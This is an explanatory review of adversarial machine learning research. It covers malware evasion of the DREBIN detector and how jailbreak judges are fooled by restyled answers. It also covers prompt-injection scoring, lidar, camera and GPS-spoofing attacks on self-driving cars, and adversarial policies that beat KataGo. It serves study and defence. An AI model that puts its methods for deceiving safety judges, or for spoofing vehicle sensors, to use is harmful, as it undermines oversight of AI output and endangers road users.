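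A stricter version of the human check is whether an image looks altered. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set three conditions for a successful attack without a norm limit. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the model must give it a different one, and people's average rating of how modified it looks must be within 0.2 points of their rating for real images. The researchers tested three attacks that recolour images and three that use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. They collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people who had passed a colour-blindness test. All six attacks failed the third condition.

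Many earlier papers either did not check how natural their images looked or relied on automated measures that predict human perception poorly. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, however, a visibly edited bird would have been a valid entry if everyone still recognised it as a bird. Gilmer and colleagues' table suggests that whether an attack has to go unnoticed depends on who is looking.

Human checks are affordable at the end of a test. Each session takes about 18 minutes, so paying 346 people at the suggested rate of £9 an hour would cost about £930. But asking people about every image an automated search tries would be far too slow. Fazlija and colleagues suggest using the AI model GPT-4o as a first screen, but it consistently flagged the images from only four of the six attacks, while people noticed all six.

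### Preserved function

For malware, the natural requirement is that the altered program still runs and does its damage. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) works out what this requires of a test.

Their main target was DREBIN, a malware detector for Android phones. It reduces each app to a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. It then adds up a weight for each feature present and flags the app if the total is too high. An attacker who knows the weights can easily work out which features to change. Building a working app with those features is harder, because the malware needs some of its suspicious features and any code added to supply a harmless one may bring others with it. Pierazzi and colleagues call attacks on the list *feature-space*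 attacks and attacks that produce a real object *problem-space* attacks. They ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to specify four things:

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make. In their own attack, these were limited to adding code.
- **Preserved semantics** means the behaviour that must survive. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave identically, so the researcher specifies a set of tests that both versions must pass in the same way.
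- **Plausibility** means that the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that simple clean-up, such as deleting unused code, doesn't undo the attack.

Some earlier attacks did not meet these requirements. One added permissions that the app never used, which a defender could detect and remove without machine learning. Another broke most of the apps it altered.

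Pierazzi and colleagues disguised malicious apps by adding pieces of code copied from harmless ones, in places where the code would never run. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware, and assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. Every altered app their software managed to produce evaded detection. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

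The attack was just as successful against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Sec-SVM looks more robust if researchers count changed features, which is a kind of norm. But the apps that evaded it were about as large and complex as those that evaded DREBIN, so the extra changes were little obstacle in practice. Sec-SVM was also more vulnerable to the test set attack, which uses unmodified malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, it missed 1,844, while DREBIN missed 622.

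The 100% success rate leaves out apps on which the code-copying software crashed. The check that altered apps still worked was also fairly weak. The researchers installed and started each one on a simulated phone, which shows that it opens but not that it still steals data. Their better argument that the apps still work is that the added code never runs, so it can't interfere with the rest.

Some ad-blockers use image recognition to find ads on a page. An ad network that wants to evade them must still show users the ad it was paid to show, and must keep the label that regulators require on ads. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) attacked seven such detectors under these conditions in *AdVersarial*.

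They presented ad-blocking as the realistic setting for small changes that Gilmer and colleagues had failed to find. The ad network has to get a particular ad through and can't keep swapping it for others until one evades the detector. It also wants users not to notice any changes to the ad. It has white-box access because the ad-blocker runs on the user's computer, where anyone can inspect it. Against the three detectors that classified the contents of page frames, attacks with L∞ changes of 2/255 or 4/255 succeeded 100% of the time. Against a detector that examined whole pages, a single reusable pattern for ads on the BBC's website succeeded 95% of the time.

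One of the seven detectors compared very coarse summaries of light and dark areas to recognise the logo that marks ads. Small pixel changes hardly affect these summaries, so a norm-based test would have rated this detector as robust. Tramèr and colleagues defeated it every time by adding up to three blank rows or columns to the logo, which users would be unlikely to notice. The ad-blocking study therefore supports treating small changes as a realistic threat, but it also supports Gilmer and colleagues' main argument, because the attacker's situation set the limits and a norm captured only some of the changes those limits allowed.

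### Judging harm

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to break its developer's rules. Developers want the model never to produce certain content, whatever the user types, so a tester has to decide whether the output is harmful but doesn't need to check that the input has kept its meaning.

Rando and colleagues, who had praised the clear goals of small-norm research, consider this a much worse position. They retitled the 2026 version of their paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They point out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that some successful attacks are trivial. For example, getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied reveals no new weakness. Early tests searched the output for set phrases. Most researchers now use a second language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues raise three objections to this.

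Automated judges make mistakes. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. People struggle too, since someone without expertise can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

Attackers can also fool the judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of a model's answers could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers that a judge missed. When they altered the answers specifically to deceive the judge, some judges classified every harmful answer as safe. A model could therefore seem robust because its writing style leads the judge to miss harmful answers.

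The third problem arises when a defence contains a filter similar to the judge. Suppose attacks produce 100 harmful answers and the judge recognises 80 of them. If the developer uses the same judge as a filter, it blocks those 80, and the other 20 reach the user. The tester then runs the judge on those 20, and it flags none of them. The measured *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that work, is 0%, but the true rate is 20%. The defence would get a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge missed.

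*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labelers. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four openly available models, using 100 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench benchmark. People then labeled 6,642 of the answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 harmful, or about 22%. The percentages printed beside the counts are reversed, but the spread of scores in the paper fits the counts. Four other judges tested on these answers did only slightly better than chance on average.

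Judges may still be useful on ordinary answers despite that result. One judge had already marked every answer in the sample as harmful, so most easy cases, such as plain refusals, were missing. The sample also can't show how many harmful answers that first judge missed. But the result is directly relevant to published attack success rates, because those rates are based on the number of answers a judge marked as harmful.

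False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One of the five, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of each request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms. The chance of at least one is over 99.99%, so the attack would appear to succeed on almost every request even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

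The paper proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of answers marked harmful that are actually harmful. If two attacks both have a reported success rate of 60%, but the judge's precision is 90% on one and 30% on the other, the corrected rates are 54% and 18%. The researchers also released ReliableBench, a set of requests on which judges are more consistent, and JudgeStressTest, a set of cases that judges get wrong. ReliableBench should make scores more trustworthy, but a test limited to requests that are easy to judge may leave out important kinds of harm.

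Even the human labellers scored only whether the model complied with the request, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. This is a reasonable test of whether the model followed its developer's rules, but it may overstate how much an attacker gains.

Testers can score some attacks on language models without a judge of harm. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material that a model reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. If the attacker's goal is to have the model send an email, the tester can check whether it sent one. Rando and colleagues note that some test environments already measure success this way, though new tasks take a lot of work to add and the environments are simulations. When the attacker wants a specific action, checking whether it happened is a better measure of success than having another model judge the output.

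### Comparing scores

Two defences tested at an L∞ limit of 8/255 have to resist the same set of changes. When perturbations need not be small, a defence might score well because its attackers were unimaginative or its judge was lenient. Rando and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to progress. They accept that open-ended attacks can expose real dangers, but for scientific understanding they recommend narrow, precisely defined problems, as small-norm attacks once were. For example, jailbreaks could be limited to a fixed-length prefix.

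The objection is right about rankings, but a norm limit alone doesn't make scores comparable. Even at a fixed limit, the score depends on the attack, as Croce and Hein's re-tests showed. Norm-based scores are comparable when testers run the same strong attacks. An open-ended benchmark can also standardise its conditions, by giving every defence the same task, attackers, amount of time and check on which attacks count.

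In Brown and colleagues' contest, each new defence had to withstand all the images that had broken earlier ones. This gave every defence a common minimum test, though old images are usually less likely to fool a new model than images made for that purpose. As another compromise, Gilmer and colleagues suggested choosing several families of changes that preserve an image's content and keeping some of them out of training. ImageNet-UA works this way, and its scores are comparable because every defence faces the same attacks.

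Some claims can be tested without ranking defences. If a developer claims that a model never confidently mistakes a bird for a bicycle, one clear photograph of a bird that the model confidently labels "bicycle" refutes the claim, however the attacker found it. Comparable scores matter when choosing between two imperfect defences.

For language models, using the same judge for both defences doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the subject of the request, so the same judge could bias the comparison towards one defence. To correct for this, testers need people to label a sample of answers from each combination of defence and attack, including answers the judge passed as safe.

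## Do several sensors make a system harder to fool?

A self-driving car usually carries several kinds of sensor, so an attacker who fools one may still fail because of another. *Sensor fusion* combines their readings into one judgement, such as "there is a pedestrian 20 metres ahead". Engineers developed it mainly to improve accuracy, but many researchers have also treated it as a general defence against attack.

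The sensors make up for each other's weaknesses:

- Cameras record colour and fine detail cheaply, but they work poorly in the dark, and a single camera can't directly measure distance.
- Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. This gives a precise three-dimensional cloud of points, without colour.
- Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. It works in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse.
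- Satellite positioning, such as GPS, locates the car itself. Cars often combine it with lidar readings matched to a map and with an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation.

### Early and late fusion

In *late fusion*, separate software for each sensor produces a list of objects, and a later step merges the lists. For example, a rule may treat a camera detection and a lidar detection as the same car if their outlines overlap enough in the picture. In *early fusion*, the software combines raw data or low-level features before it looks for objects. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, use this division to review 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars. Many current systems fall in between, using neural networks that extract features from each sensor's data and then merge the features. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, count these systems as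 early fusion, while Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, call them mid-level.

When late fusion follows written rules, engineers can inspect them and add safety measures by hand. Learned fusion can be more accurate, but training determines how much each sensor counts. Engineers can't simply look this up, so it is hard to predict how many sensors an attacker has to fool.

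### The cheapest set of sensors

Suppose a car has three sensors, which take 10, 30 and 50 units of effort to fool, and the car accepts whatever the majority report. An attacker must then fool two sensors, which takes at least 10 + 30 = 40 units. That is four times the effort needed to fool the weakest sensor, but less than the 50 units needed to fool a car that used only the strongest one.

The attack costs even less if one object can fool two sensors at once. If an object that fools both the second and third sensors costs 35, the whole attack costs 35. If a learned fusion model relies so heavily on the first sensor that fooling that sensor alone changes the output, the attack costs only 10.

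In general, the attack cost is the price of the cheapest set of channels that changes the fused output:

attack cost = minimum over C in W of price(C)

Here W contains every set of channels that is enough to produce the output the attacker wants, and price(C) is the cost of fooling all the channels in C together.

W depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to hide a real obstacle, so that the car hits it, or invent a false one, so that the car brakes suddenly. If each sensor costs the same to fool either way, the prices are:

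| The car reports an obstacle if | Cost of hiding one | Cost of inventing one |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects it | 90 | 10 |
| At least two sensors detect it | 40 | 40 |
| All three sensors detect it | 10 | 90 |

A rule that makes one attack harder can make the other easier. Extra sensors also don't help with something they can't measure. Lidar and radar don't record the colour of a traffic light, so an attacker who wants a car to mistake red for green only has to fool the camera.

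### One object that fools both sensors

The usual argument for fusion relies on at least one sensor still being right during an attack. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested this assumption by looking for a single object that both sensors' software would miss. Changing an object's shape affects both the lidar points and the camera image, whereas a coloured sticker hardly affects lidar.

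The attack started with ordinary objects (a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car) and moved points on their surfaces by up to 2 cm in each direction. The search followed the gradients of both sensors' networks, so it required white-box access. The networks came from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that use rule-based late fusion.

The researchers digitally inserted each object 7 metres ahead of the car in 100 recorded road scenes. They counted an attack as successful only if the camera and lidar networks both missed the object, in which case no rule for merging their detections could recover it. The attack succeeded in every scene for the cone and the bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes for the toy car, depending on the networks. Randomly changing the cone by a similar amount succeeded in only 8% of scenes.

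The physical tests were more limited. With a lidar on a real vehicle, the software detected an ordinary 75 cm cube in 84 of 99 frames and a specially shaped one in 1 of 108. To test both sensors together, Cao and colleagues built a model road at about one-seventh scale. An altered cone evaded both sensors at 18 of 20 positions, while the software detected an ordinary cone at 19 of them. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one every time in another 100. The researchers did not run the whole attack on a full-size car or test learned fusion.

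An attacker could also use a separate device for each sensor. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create phantom objects. But two devices cost more than one and must be synchronized, so Cao and colleagues looked for a single object instead.

### When a fusion model relies on the camera

When a model learns to combine camera and lidar data, an attacker may not need to fool both sensors. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an object designed to sit on a car's roof and make other cars' software miss the car carrying it. A single design had to work on every car in a dataset. The tests were simulated, and the attacker had white-box access to a model that fuses camera and lidar features. The data came from KITTI, a public collection of recorded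 drives, and XENITH, a larger collection from North American cities.

They optimised the object against the camera part of the model, the lidar part or both. An attack succeeded if it made the model miss a car it had previously detected or detect a car that wasn't there.

| Detector | Part the object was optimised against | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.2% | 32.6% |
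| Camera and lidar | None (random object) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Adding a camera made the detector much harder to fool through lidar. But an attacker who could also target the camera did about as well on KITTI as against lidar alone, and considerably better on XENITH. Most of that success came from attacking the camera, since also optimising against lidar added only 0.2 points on XENITH.

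The object appeared in both sensors' data in every test, even when the researchers optimised it against only one sensor. The "camera" row therefore doesn't show what happens when an attacker leaves the lidar data untouched.

Cheng and colleagues did test that attacker, using printed patches that affect only the camera and are cheaper than the lasers or industrial 3D printers used in earlier attacks on fusion. Lidar generally matters more than the camera for locating objects in three dimensions, so one might expect fusion models to withstand such an attack. The researchers used the gradients of six camera-lidar models to design two kinds of patch, one lying on the road and one attached to the object they wanted to hide.

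They measured the road patch's effect using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses objects or reports false ones. For the attached patch, they measured the model's confidence that the target object was there.

| Fusion model | Precision, no patch | Precision, patch on road | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
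| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |

The road patch badly degraded the performance of two models and had almost no effect on the other four. A patch on the object itself worked against all six, lowering average confidence by 79%. The same attack lowered the confidence of a camera-only model by 90%, so lidar gave only a little protection.

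Most of these tests were digital, but Cheng and colleagues ran one that was partly physical. They photographed real people with and without the patch and replaced the front camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The patch lowered the average confidence of pedestrian detections from 0.672 to 0.217. The lidar data came from the original drive, so this was not a test of a complete car.

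Cheng and colleagues argue that a fusion model is only as strong as its most vulnerable sensor. This fits their attacks with attached patches but is too strong as a general claim. In tests by Tu and colleagues, adding a camera protected against attacks aimed at lidar, and an attacker would have to fool two sensors in a system that took a majority vote among three.

Cameras seem to be the weak point when paired with radar too. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance, against eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance. Moderate camera disturbances caused severe errors, while radar disturbances did less harm, particularly to object detection. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' dependence on detailed camera features and partly to how the models filter and weight radar points.

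The camera disturbances were blurs and lens distortions that were not optimised against each model, so a determined attacker might do more damage through either sensor. There is also no common scale for comparing the strength of a blur with that of a radar disturbance. The results show which disturbances did more harm at the chosen settings, but not which sensor takes less effort to attack.

### False lidar points that match the camera

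In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked only the lidar. Their attacker uses a laser to add false points to the lidar's point cloud and needs no knowledge of the car's software.

Fusion worked well against a simple version of this attack. When the false points imitated a car where the camera showed none, the attack succeeded less than about 5% of the time against three of the four fusion systems tested. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

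The researchers then placed the false points in front of or behind a real car, in the same line of sight. A single camera's image shows a car's direction but not its distance, so it is consistent with a car at either position. The fusion software may match the car in the image to the false points and report it in the wrong place, or report a second car. The researchers call this a *frustum attack*, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that corresponds to an outline in a camera image.

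This attack worked against all eight systems tested, three using lidar alone and five using fusion. Testing on seven of these involved more than 75 million simulated attacks on KITTI scenes. The attacker could create a phantom with nearly every target car 15 to 40 metres away. At 35 metres, the attacker could hide about half the target cars from every system but one.

These figures count a car as vulnerable if any tested number and placement of false points worked. An attacker on a real road can try only one combination at any given moment, so a single attempt would succeed less often. But an attack may need to succeed in only a few frames. In one simulated sequence at a junction, the system accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds and predicted a collision with a car that did not exist.

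For the eighth system, Apollo, the researchers added false points to data from a simulated drive and replayed the resulting control decisions. The car braked sharply and stopped in its lane. In a physical demonstration, they moved a cluster of false points towards and away from a real target car, but the laser and the car under attack were stationary. They did not demonstrate the harder task of aiming at a moving car.

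A camera and a lidar both measure direction, but in these systems only the lidar measured distance. The attacker targeted distance, for which the car had only one source of evidence.

### When false GPS readings take over

Fusion also helps a car work out its own position. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied Apollo's positioning system, which combines GPS, lidar matched to a detailed map, and an inertial unit. The system's average error in normal driving was about 5 cm. The paper's attacker follows the car and transmits false GPS signals but doesn't interfere with the other sensors.

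Apollo combines the readings with a *Kalman filter*, which gives more weight to more certain information. In one dimension, the filter keeps an estimated position x and a variance P, which is larger when the estimate is less certain. A new reading z, with variance R, updates them as follows:

new x = x + K(z − x), where K = P / (P + R)

new P = (1 − K) × P

To guard against faulty readings, the filter first calculates (z − x)² / (P + R). If the result is above about 3.84, the filter treats the reading as an outlier and discards it or reduces its effect.

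This safeguard can help the attacker. In a simplified example, suppose the car's true and estimated positions are both 0, and P is 0.04. GPS and lidar readings each have a variance of 0.01, with distances in metres.

1. A false GPS reading puts the car at 0.4. The outlier test gives 0.16 / 0.05 = 3.2, so the filter accepts it.
2. K is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, so the estimate moves to 0.32 and P falls to 0.008.
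3. The lidar correctly puts the car at 0. The outlier test now gives 0.32² / 0.018 = 5.7, so the filter treats the correct reading as the outlier.

If the filter had started with less uncertainty in its estimate (P = 0.0025), the false reading would have scored 12.8 and failed the test in step 1. The largest false reading it would have accepted, about 0.22 metres, would have moved the estimate by only 4 cm.

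Shen and colleagues found both situations in real data. They searched for the most damaging sequence of false readings in each ten-second stretch of a recorded drive. In 76% of the stretches, even that sequence shifted the estimated position by less than 0.895 metres, the distance needed to send the car off a local road. In 14%, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres because the filter had begun to reject the lidar. They call this the *take-over effect*. It occurred when the filter or the lidar positioning was unusually uncertain, and never in a synthetic drive without sensor noise.

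The attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty, but can probe with small errors, watch how the car moves, and increase the errors once it starts to drift. In tests on six recorded drives, with two minutes for each attack, this sent the car off the road at least 97% of the time and into the oncoming lane at least 91% of the time. Random false readings, tested on one of the drives, sent it off the road 3.7% of the time and into the oncoming lane 0.2% of the time.

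The highest success rates came from choosing the best settings for each drive after seeing the results. When the researchers chose settings using other drives, success averaged 84.2% and 80.7%. They also crashed a simulated car running the complete Apollo system, but did not attack a real car on a road.

The channels an attacker needs to falsify can therefore change from moment to moment. False GPS signals alone were usually not enough, but at some moments they were, and an attacker who can follow a car for two minutes can wait for such a moment. Shen and colleagues cite a price of $223 for a basic GPS spoofer, which excludes the cost of tracking the car accurately. They suggest using a second self-driving car for the tracking.

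### Checking the sensors against each other

Some defences compare the sensors and discount any that disagree with the rest. *Fusion is Not Enough* and the GPS attack both leave at least one sensor with correct readings, so a good comparison might detect these attacks. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) proposes a fusion method based on this idea and tests it on models with three sources of information, which recognise actions, detect objects on roads or judge sentiment. Standard models were vulnerable to worst-case changes in any one source. The new method improved robustness without lowering performance on unaltered inputs.

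Such a method is meant to remove from W every set that contains only one channel. In the example with prices of 10, 30 and 50, success would raise the attack cost from 10 to at least 40, unless one object could fool two sensors. The method doesn't offer this protection against an attacker who controls two sources. A third source also helps, because with only two, a disagreement doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

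Comparing two sensors can only work on something they both measure. LIFE, for example, is a defence that checks lidar against camera images. Hallyburton and colleagues argued that LIFE would fail against the frustum attack because it compares the sensors from the camera's viewpoint, where the false points line up with a real car. They did not run the attack against LIFE, but its designers had listed false points behind or very near real objects as a weakness.

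Hallyburton and colleagues tested three defences that look for physically implausible lidar data. One missed at least 92% of the frustum attacks and another missed 90%. The third, ShadowCatcher, checks whether an object casts a plausible "shadow", a region behind it that the laser can't reach. On four fusion systems, it missed 58% to 91% of the attacks and wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild the defences because no code was available, and their version of ShadowCatcher did worse than the original paper reported. They say the original settings were tuned on the test data.

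LIFE and the 2022 method both defend systems by checking consistency between sensors, so Khan and colleagues overstate the gap when they list such defences as missing from the field. The harder problem is finding a check that an attacker can't pass by making the false data consistent.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the model itself. On XENITH, Tu and colleagues used adversarial training to cut the attack's overall success rate from 49.8% to 15.0%. Combining this training with layers that clean up the camera features cut the rate to 10.8%, with little loss of accuracy on normal inputs. The combination reduced the rate of hidden cars from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the rate of phantom cars only from 11.8% to 7.5%.

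The phantoms persisted partly because the model sometimes matched camera pixels to the wrong lidar points. Objects far apart on the road can appear almost next to each other in a picture, and a rotating lidar scans over a period of time while the camera captures an instant. Adversarial training doesn't correct that mismatch. Tu and colleagues also trained and tested the defence on the same kind of rooftop object, and they acknowledge that it may not resist others.

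Cao and colleagues had less success defending against their altered objects. The best defence they tried, smoothing the sensor data, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 66%, and they did not redesign the attack to get round it. They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars in different positions, but note that an object's shape also affects radar.

A system may also detect an attack but have no safe way to respond. Shen and colleagues suggest using a camera to check that the car is still in its lane, which could reveal a false GPS position. But a car without a reliable position may not be able to find the hard shoulder, and stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous too.

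### What existing benchmarks test

In *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a public benchmark and found current systems vulnerable to faults that can happen without an attacker, such as bad weather and misaligned sensors. These faults matter for safety, but random faults are a poor substitute for attacks, just as they are for image classifiers. The random changes to the traffic cone and the random GPS errors rarely succeeded.

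Fault tests can still help find weak points. If blurring the camera is enough to make a system fail, an attacker who can blur it doesn't need to attack the other sensors.

DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, created a more security-minded programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It complained that existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. DARPA (2021) listed a testbed for defences among the programme's core objectives. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception*, DARPA also criticises simple robustness measures that may have little to do with security, and proposes tests based on scenarios.

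Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research produced the public tools, including Armory, a virtual platform for running the tests. Scenarios suit sensor fusion because they can specify where the attacker is and which sensors they can reach. For instance, a person beside the road can put up a printed patch, while someone in a car behind can transmit false GPS signals. But a score from one scenario covers only the channels that its attacker uses, and a different attacker may have an easier way to fool the system.

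### Reporting a result for every set of sensors

A car with three sensors has seven possible sets of one or more sensors to attack, and a car with four has fifteen. A benchmark should test attacks on each set and report the attacker's goal, access, spending and success rate. It should report separate results for attacks that hide an obstacle and attacks that make the car detect one that isn't there.

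The table below adds invented success rates to the earlier example. The sensors are now a camera, a lidar and a radar, which cost 10, 30 and 50 to attack separately. Attacking the camera and lidar together with one object costs 35.

| Sensors attacked | Price | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10 | 20% |
| Lidar | 30 | 15% |
| Radar | 50 | 5% |
| Camera and lidar | 35 | 80% |
| Camera and radar | 60 | 70% |
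| Lidar and radar | 80 | 60% |
| All three | 85 | 95% |

An attack that must succeed at least half the time costs 35, while one that needs to succeed only one time in five costs 10. A single figure for the whole system would hide this difference. The designer can also use the table to decide what to fix first. Making the shared object less effective would affect these costs, but making radar harder to fool would not.

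Readers can use such a table to check the quality of the attacks. Someone who can attack both the camera and the lidar can choose to attack only the camera, so the best attack available to them must be at least as strong as the best attack on the camera alone. If the measured success rate falls when the attacker gains a sensor, the search failed to find the strongest attack.

The benchmark should also test each sensor's software alone, to show whether fusion has helped. Without the lidar-only result from Tu and colleagues, nobody could have known that adding a camera made the XENITH detector easier to fool overall. For attacks on a moving car, the results should include how long the attacker had and what the car finally did, since a missed detection in one frame may be harmless, while a false detection may cause an emergency stop.

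There aren't yet enough published results to fill in such a table for any one car. Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, Hallyburton and colleagues only the lidar, and Cao and colleagues both together. These three studies mostly attacked different models. Zhou and colleagues attacked the camera and the radar separately and left joint attacks for future work.

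## Can a defender train on each new attack as it appears?

In most robustness tests, the defence does not change once the attack begins. But a company that runs its own model can keep changing it, and may not need to anticipate every attack if it can patch the model soon after each one appears.

The board game Go is a favourable place to test this idea. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any person, and an attacker can make only legal moves. An attack succeeds if the attacker wins the game, so nobody has to judge the result.

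### An attack on a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

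The attackers had what they call grey-box access. They could run KataGo's network on any position and see its outputs, but they could not see its weights or gradients. They trained a second program, the adversary, as follows:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
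3. It learns only from its own moves, so it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, the researchers switch to a later version of KataGo, and eventually let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule by hand that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

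They ran the same training method against the patched program, which exposed a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo needs over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

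Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100, a data-centre processor). Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, though a later estimate is 10%. The adversary loses to amateurs, but people can learn its method. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

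### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023 the patch seemed to have worked, as the patched network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against patched networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

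*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own patch, which had by then been running for much longer. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training the adversary against the new KataGo. The third was a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why they misjudge large rings.

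All three defenses worked well against the original adversary. It never beat the patched KataGo, posed little threat to the program from the nine rounds, and won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Adversaries trained against the defended programs did much better. The table gives the extra computation used to train each one, excluding the computation already used for the older adversary it started from.

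| Defended program | New attack | Extra GPU-days | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 1,701 | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 293 | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the same nine rounds | 5,114 in all | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
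| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from an early adversary | 1,237 | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 409 | 78% at 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from the first ring attack in the table to KataGo's training games. The May 2024 version still lost most of its games against an attack that used a larger ring.

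The new rings look much like the old one to a person, and an amateur could defend against all of them almost every time. The patched programs seem to have learned particular shapes rather than the general idea. After nine rounds of training, the program also played worse, losing 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from.

*Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language summary of this work, says that the new attacks took more computation to find than an attack on undefended KataGo. This is true of the May 2024 attack if all its training is counted from scratch, which comes to 3,671 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the attack on undefended KataGo. An attacker who has kept an earlier adversary needs only 293 additional GPU-days.

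A defence that does well against an old attack can still lose to a new one. A later defence, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), mixes transformer and convolutional layers in one network. In its tests, the original adversary played 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.4% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. The mixed network clearly handles rings better, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. The transformer in the table also did well against the original adversary, then lost 78% of its games to a new one.

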